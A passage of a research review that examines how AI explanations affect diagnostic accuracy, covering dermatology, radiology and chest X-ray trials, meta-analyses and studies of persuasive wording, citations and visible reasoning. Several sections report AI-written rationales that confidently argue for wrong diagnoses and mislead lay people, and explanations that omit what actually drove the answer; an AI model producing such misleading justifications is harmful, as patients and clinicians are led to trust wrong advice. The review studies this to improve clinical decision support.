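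The largest of the five positive studies surveyed 295 physicians in Taiwan. Those who saw AI results as more explainable were more inclined to trust them, but this doesn't show that adding an explanation would increase trust. Another of the five did not report how many clinicians took part. Of the three studies that found no effect, one had only two physicians and another was Gaube's experiment with 223, the largest of the ten that compared advice with and without an explanation. The five-to-three count is less convincing if one gives experiments more weight than surveys.

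More trust would not necessarily be better, either. In one of the two studies with varied results, 41 physicians and pharmacists reviewed chemotherapy prescriptions. They were more inclined to accept the AI's recommendations when these came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify incorrect recommendations.

### Meta-analyses of decisions

A meta-analysis avoids some of these problems by combining effect sizes and giving more weight to precise studies. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined experiments from 27 articles in which people chose from a fixed set of answers. People did better with explained AI advice than with no help, in a comparison covering 4,589 participants. Explanations added only a small gain over AI advice without explanations, in a comparison covering 7,706 participants.

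The size of that gain is uncertain because studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger improvements, and combining studies does not remove a bias they share. Haag covers decision tasks in general, so the average gain among clinicians may differ. An earlier meta-analysis of nine articles by Schemmer and colleagues found that explanations had no effect beyond that of the AI's predictions.

Haag's meta-analysis found no significant difference between attributions, counterfactuals and example-based explanations, while the chest X-ray trial found a clear advantage for marked regions over similar images. The trial randomly assigned explanations to physicians and kept everything else the same. The studies in a meta-analysis also differ in their tasks, participants and AI models, which can easily hide the effect of the format. The best format probably depends on the task, since a box marking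 part of an image is useful for finding a fracture but would not help with choosing an insulin dose.

Some researchers have looked for ways other than explanations to improve decisions. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalysed 16 experimental conditions in which 1,423 people received AI advice with explanations. It compared them with a method in which people and the AI judge each case independently and a fixed procedure combines their answers. The combined answers were more accurate in 11 of the 16 comparisons. Among expert dermatologists, explanations brought no improvement over plain advice, while the combined method raised accuracy by 3 percentage points. The method did worse in the experiment with hotel reviews, where people working alone were right only 51.1% of the time, so their judgments could add almost nothing.

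## Trials of explanations written by language models

Written rationales are easier to read than heatmaps, and anyone with a chatbot can get one for a photograph of their own skin. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested such rationales on 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the results in August 2026.

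Members of the public looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. They first read a guide to the warning signs of melanoma, such as asymmetry and an irregular border. They received advice from an image model, and the researchers chose the photographs so that this advice was right for exactly 10 of the 12. One group saw only the model's answer and its confidence. The other groups also saw a heatmap, three similar images or a written rationale.

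An image model made the diagnoses, and GPT-4V, a language model that can process images, wrote the rationales. The researchers gave GPT-4V the image model's answer, right or wrong, and asked it to explain why that answer was correct. The table shows how each display changed people's accuracy, in percentage points, compared with working without AI.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
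|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With a heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With a written rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Rationales helped most when the AI was right and hurt most when it was wrong. In every row, the loss is about 1.6 or 1.7 times the gain, which suggests that the displays differed mainly in how strongly they made people agree with the AI. The losses are larger because people were right on about 70% of the photographs without help, so there were more correct answers to lose than wrong ones to fix.

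People did not seem to judge the rationales by their content. Three dermatologists rated every explanation for correctness and informativeness. When the AI was right, people shown poorly rated rationales were 11.7 points more accurate than people shown poorly rated heatmaps (p = 0.002) and 9.2 points more accurate than those shown poorly rated similar images (p = 0.011).

The rationales rarely contained invented details. More often, they cited warning signs that were only partly present or hard to see. In one case, the image model misclassified an unusual but benign mole as a melanoma, and the rationale included the statement that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". That may well have been true of the mole, and it probably sounded authoritative to people who had just read that asymmetry is a warning sign. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may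 also have encouraged a confident tone.

When the AI was wrong, rationales also weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy (p < 0.001). *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, describes how this could affect a clinic. A doctor whose patient arrives convinced of a wrong answer has to find the right diagnosis and also talk the patient out of that answer.

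### How accurate the AI would have to be

The break-even formula given earlier shows when rationales are better than bare predictions for these lay people. Rationales added 13.4 − 8.6 = 4.8 points when the AI was right and cost 21.1 − 14.6 = 6.5 points when it was wrong:

6.5 / (4.8 + 6.5) = 58%

Rationales therefore improve average accuracy only if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. The AI in the experiment was right 83% of the time, and people who saw its rationales gained 2.9 points more than people who saw only its predictions.

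This threshold is lower than the one for a prediction shown alone, which by the same calculation helps lay people only if the AI is right more than 63% of the time (14.6/23.2). Judged by average accuracy alone, an AI accurate enough to show to these people would also be accurate enough to show with a rationale.

With an AI that is right 83% of the time, rationales lose their advantage once a mistake after wrong advice does more than about 3.7 times as much harm as a mistake after right advice. If it does five times as much harm, the AI has to be right more than 87% of the time for rationales to keep their advantage. Missing a melanoma can be fatal, whereas mistaking a mole for one usually leads to an unnecessary appointment. In this experiment, the AI mostly helped people recognise harmless moles, on which their accuracy rose by 11.1 points. Half the photographs showed melanomas, so the overall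 gain of 6.1 points means that accuracy on melanomas rose by only about 1 point.

The 58% figure is also uncertain. After statistical adjustment, the additional loss from rationales when the AI was wrong was 4.8 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 9.3, p = 0.035). If the gain stays at 4.8 points, the break-even accuracy could be anywhere between 6% and 66% over that interval. Overall accuracy did not differ statistically significantly between the four displays.

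### Primary care physicians

The physicians had a much harder task. They saw a photograph of a skin condition, without the patient's history, and typed up to three possible diagnoses. Most of the 12 cases showed one of four conditions, including Lyme disease and a rare lymphoma of the skin. The researchers chose cases so that the AI was right about 79% of the time, although it was only 48% accurate on the four conditions in ordinary testing.

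Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases. AI advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points on average. The gain was largest with the bare prediction (25.8 points) and smallest with the written rationale (17.7 points), but this difference of 8.1 points could easily be due to chance (p = 0.268).

Wrong advice from the AI did not detectably lower the physicians' accuracy with any of the four displays (p = 0.328 or higher). Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resist the AI's mistakes. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports Xu's explanation that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against it, while lay people use the AI's rationale to form an opinion.

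However, the physicians' unaided accuracy was so low that wrong advice could hardly reduce it. About 380 of their judgements involved wrong advice. If they would have been right on 11.5% of those without help, the AI could have turned only about 44 right answers into wrong ones. A physician who replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's would have been misled without any change in accuracy. Physicians who so rarely recognised these conditions probably also could not have reliably recognised bad advice about them.

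A comparison with 320 medical students who did the same task is more informative. Xu and colleagues called participants deferential if they were right only on cases that the AI also got right. The share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among the students than among the physicians (p = 0.037). But this definition doesn't separate deference from lack of skill, because someone who ignored the AI and could not diagnose the two or three cases it got wrong would also count as deferential. Deferential members of the public had been less accurate without AI (65.8%) than the others (72.5%), which is unsurprising for the same reason.

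Rationales seemed to improve the physicians' sense of when they were right. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with rationales and 0.08 without AI (p = 0.018 for the difference). When the AI was wrong, the other displays weakened this correlation but rationales did not (p = 0.010). Xu and colleagues suggest that physicians were wary of the rationales and so thought harder. A higher correlation does not mean that the physicians' overall level of confidence was right, and rationales raised it by 3.5 points (p = 0.003) while adding the least to their accuracy.

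### Advice before or after a first judgement

In both experiments, half the participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. The other half saw the AI's advice immediately, then reconsidered their answer with the advice hidden. The order did not significantly affect final accuracy for the public (p = 0.650) or the physicians (p = 0.572).

Seeing the advice first may still have made people more deferential. Among the public, the share of deferential participants was 8.4 points higher on average, but the difference was not significant for any display (p = 0.067 to 0.170). Among physicians who saw rationales, the share was 19 points higher, but Xu and colleagues give no p-value with this figure. Each combination of display and order had about 19 physicians, so a 19-point difference is about three or four people.

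The university accounts are more definite. Columbia DBMI says the order mattered almost as much as the participants' expertise, and Zewe suggests that systems should ask users for their diagnosis before showing the AI's. That precaution is reasonable and fits the earlier evidence that delaying advice reduces over-reliance, but this trial gives it little support. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which clinicians received AI advice as either a first or a second opinion, and both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources.

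### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found a more favourable result for written explanations in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They recruited 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each read 20 short case descriptions with CT or MRI images and typed a diagnosis.

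One group worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: an answer with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. GPT-4 made its own diagnoses, and the researchers did not correct its errors.

Gains in the table are in percentage points over working without AI, with 95% confidence intervals. The last two columns show how often radiologists gave GPT-4's diagnosis as their own. The ranges in those columns cover both cases where GPT-4's explanation was correct and cases where it contained errors.

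| Format | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 75% | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list | 65% for the top diagnosis, 80% for any of the five | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists given step-by-step reasoning did 7.2 points better than those given only the answer (p = 0.040) and 9.7 points better than those given a ranked list (p = 0.004). They did not find the advice noticeably more helpful than the other groups did.

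The ranked list led to by far the most agreement with wrong advice, although it resembles the way doctors normally consider several possibilities. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options make a list look complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. The Japanese physicians described earlier, who often failed to notice that the right diagnosis was missing from a list of ten, may have had the same problem. The formats can't be compared exactly, because GPT-4 was wrong about different cases in each, and some wrong diagnoses are more tempting than others. Its top diagnosis was wrong in seven cases with the ranked list and in four with step-by-step reasoning.

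### Did the reasoning cause the gain?

The figures for wrong advice only weakly support Spitzer and colleagues' argument that radiologists used the written steps to find errors in the advice. Radiologists who saw the steps followed wrong advice about 30% of the time, no better than the 25% to 31% among those who saw only an answer. They also accepted right diagnoses slightly more often when the reasoning contained errors (94.0%) than when it was correct (90.8%), so they probably were not checking the reasoning closely.

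More accurate advice explains part of the gain. GPT-4 was correct in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned in steps and in 15 when it only gave an answer. Radiologists followed correct advice about nine times in ten, so the one additional correct answer could have accounted for up to 4.5 of the 7.2 percentage points gained.

The researchers tried to separate the effect of the explanation's format from the effect of GPT-4's correctness. In a regression that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, radiologists still did better with step-by-step reasoning than with the answer only (p = 0.016). Another analysis kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally correct in all three formats. In those cases, radiologists were right 77.6% of the time without AI, 89.6% with the answer only, 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 95.8% with the ranked list. Step-by-step reasoning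 no longer had a significant advantage over the answer only, and the ranked list did at least as well as the reasoning.

That second analysis is weak evidence against the written steps. The percentages suggest that only about eight cases remained. Radiologists with ranked lists got nearly all of them right, so these cases can have included very little wrong advice, too little to test whether written steps help people catch errors. The main result also weakened when the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics. Step-by-step reasoning still clearly beat working without AI, but its advantages over the answer only (p = 0.081) and the ranked list (p = 0.325) were not significant.

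The trial therefore gives good evidence that radiologists do better with GPT-4 when it reasons in steps, but it does not establish that the improvement comes from reading the steps. Researchers could test this by showing half the radiologists the full step-by-step diagnoses and the other half only the final answers from those same diagnoses.

### Why the two trials differ

Written explanations helped the radiologists most and the primary care physicians least. Compared with an answer alone, explanations produced an estimated gain of 7.2 points for the radiologists (0.3 to 14.2) and an estimated loss of 8.1 points for the physicians (a gain of 4.4 to a loss of 20.7). The two results may be closer than they look, because a small benefit of 1 to 4 points would fit both ranges.

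If the difference is real, the design of the trials may account for some of it. Xu and colleagues gave every group advice from the same image model, so only the display varied. In the radiology trial, changing the format also changed the advice.

Expertise probably matters too. A radiologist who reads that a liver lesion has a calcified rim can look for the rim on the scan. Most lay people cannot tell whether a mole's border is irregular enough to be a warning sign, so they rely on a similar explanation to know what to see. The primary care physicians had medical training but were working outside their specialty, from photographs alone.

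Whether a model explains its own answer or another model's may also matter. GPT-4V had to defend an answer that another model had already given, so it argued for wrong answers as readily as for right ones. In the radiology trial, GPT-4 explained its own diagnosis and was instructed to reason towards it. When that diagnosis was wrong, the reasoning always contained errors too, which an attentive radiologist could find. However, the tests of faithfulness showed that a model's explanation of its own answer can leave out what determined the answer.

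### Text and heatmaps on chest X-rays

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, compared written explanations with heatmaps. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays, 20 with each of four displays: the AI's suggested finding alone, with a heatmap, with a written explanation, or with both. The suggestion was right 70% of the time. A model trained on radiologists' reports wrote each explanation to fit the finding already predicted.

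Averaged over all the X-rays, the four displays did not differ significantly. When the AI was wrong, people with text alone were 6.2 points less accurate than people with heatmaps and 7.3 points less accurate than people with both. People with text alone agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time overall, compared with 63.8% for people with the other displays.

Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was clinically correct. An explanation could rate well even when the AI's suggestion was wrong, because it could describe real features of an X-ray and draw the wrong conclusion from them. Text explanations were especially misleading when they were mostly accurate but the suggestion was wrong. People who saw them were then 10.1 points more likely to agree with the suggestion than people who saw no explanation. The rationale about the asymmetrical mole may have misled people in the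 same way. Checking each statement in a rationale is therefore not enough, because every statement can be true of a patient who has a different disease from the one the AI suggested.

Text and heatmaps together worked best when right suggestions came with good explanations and wrong suggestions came with poor ones. People were then 6.3 points more accurate than with no explanation. But a hospital cannot arrange this in advance, because it would have to know which suggestions were wrong. The combination was also the slowest display, at 43 seconds per X-ray compared with 36 seconds without an explanation.

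Participants preferred text and liked heatmaps least. On average, they believed the model with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the model with text, although all four displays used the same model. Text also led participants to accept wrong advice most often.

### Persuasive wording

If rationales work by persuasion, more persuasive wording should increase agreement. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 320 lay people. Participants judged whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. They saw a prediction from GPT-4o, either alone or with an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The model was right about 67% to 76% of the time, depending on the task and style.

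None of the explanations significantly changed accuracy (p = 0.44). Neutral explanations made people follow the model more often than the prediction alone did (p = 0.03). The increase was marginal with persuasive wording and seemed to taper off with extremely persuasive wording, perhaps because people found it unconvincing. People also took much longer to decide.

Ordinary explanations were enough to increase agreement, so a neutral tone is no safeguard. In an exploratory analysis, agreement rose at least as much for wrong predictions as for right ones in some conditions, even though participants learned after every decision whether they had been right. Clinicians often wait weeks for such feedback, or never get it.

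### Showing separate assessments

Breaking an AI system's advice into parts might help expose errors. A system that reads both a scan and a patient's record could show what it concluded from each, and a conflict between them could serve as a warning. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, from November 2026, tested this idea with 240 lay people who judged whether used-car prices were reasonable. All participants saw an overall verdict from GPT-5.1, and half also saw its verdicts from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone.

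The extra verdicts led people to follow right advice more often (74.7% of the time, up from 69.8%, p = 0.004) but to override wrong advice less often (35.8%, down from 41.9%, p = 0.040). At these rates, the verdicts improve overall accuracy only if the AI is right more than about 55% of the time. The AI was right 75% of the time, and overall accuracy rose by about 2 points, but this gain was not statistically significant.

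The whole effect came from cases in which the two separate verdicts agreed. In those cases, people followed correct advice more often (80.0% instead of 70.8%) and overrode wrong advice less often (25.0% instead of 37.5%). When the verdicts conflicted, showing them changed almost nothing. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether or not the verdicts conflicted. Agreement was therefore no evidence that the overall verdict was right, but people treated it as confirmation.

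Agreement between a scan and a blood test is often good evidence for a diagnosis, but two readings by one language model can share the same mistake. People who see both readings may count them as two independent opinions. Before displaying both, a hospital could check on past cases whether the system is more accurate when the readings agree. If it is, the display could state the difference, for example "right in 9 of 10 cases when both agree and 6 of 10 when they conflict".

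### Citations from a newer model

The skin and radiology trials both used GPT-4-generation models, and Xu and colleagues collected their data in 2024. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so they can more easily pass any break-even accuracy. The used-car experiment suggests that people are no better at spotting the mistakes that remain.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested their system, CORA, which searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports before it answers, then links its answer to the sources. With GPT-5 as the underlying model, CORA scored 93.0% on 2,207 dermatology questions. For the trial with physicians, the researchers used a weaker open model, Llama 4 Scout.

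Forty-six physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 questions. They then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each source supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved and one got worse. In total, they changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones.

The sources strongly predicted whether physicians changed their minds. The table covers the cases in which changing or keeping an answer mattered most.

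| | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong first answers corrected after right advice | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Right first answers kept after wrong advice | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The physicians had good reason to pay attention to the sources, because CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found a supporting source and 65.8% of the others. A sensible reader will therefore trust well-supported answers more, and will be most likely to be misled when one of them is wrong.

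The trial does not show that the citations caused these changes. Physicians who found CORA's answer convincing may have been more willing to see support for it in the sources, despite instructions to judge the two separately. The trial also had no group that saw the answers without sources. The physicians had to rate every source, so they probably read them more carefully than they normally would. In the fact-checking experiment in Sun's thesis, where opening the evidence was optional, participants who said they relied more on the AI tended to use its explanations, while those who said they relied on it less tended to use the evidence.

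### Visible reasoning

Many newer models display their reasoning, or a summary of it, as they work. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (November 2026) argue that this display encourages people to defer to the model. The paper is conceptual and includes no experiment of its own.

The argument is that phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" make a system seem to think, and so seem like a possible adviser. People defer to it only when they also believe it knows more than they do, and AI's reputation leads them to believe this. The system's conclusion may then replace a doctor's own weighing of the evidence instead of adding to it. Lack and colleagues cite a study in which some clinical users, on seeing explanations that contradicted medical facts, responded that "the model must know something I don't".

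They conclude that developers should stop asking models to give users reasons. They would justify using an AI system the way doctors justify using a drug whose mechanism is unknown, with clinical studies showing that it improves outcomes. They add that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a wrong answer may not lead anyone to reject the answer.

The radiology trial is some evidence against such a broad rule. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed wrong advice no more often than those who saw only an answer, and they made the most accurate diagnoses. Removing all reasons would also remove any facts in them that a doctor could check.

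A narrower change would keep the facts but drop wording that presents the model as thinking. Researchers could test this by giving clinicians the same advice in two forms, one with first-person reasoning and the other with the same findings in a plain list linked to the scan or record. If Lack and colleagues are right, clinicians should accept more wrong advice with the first-person version.
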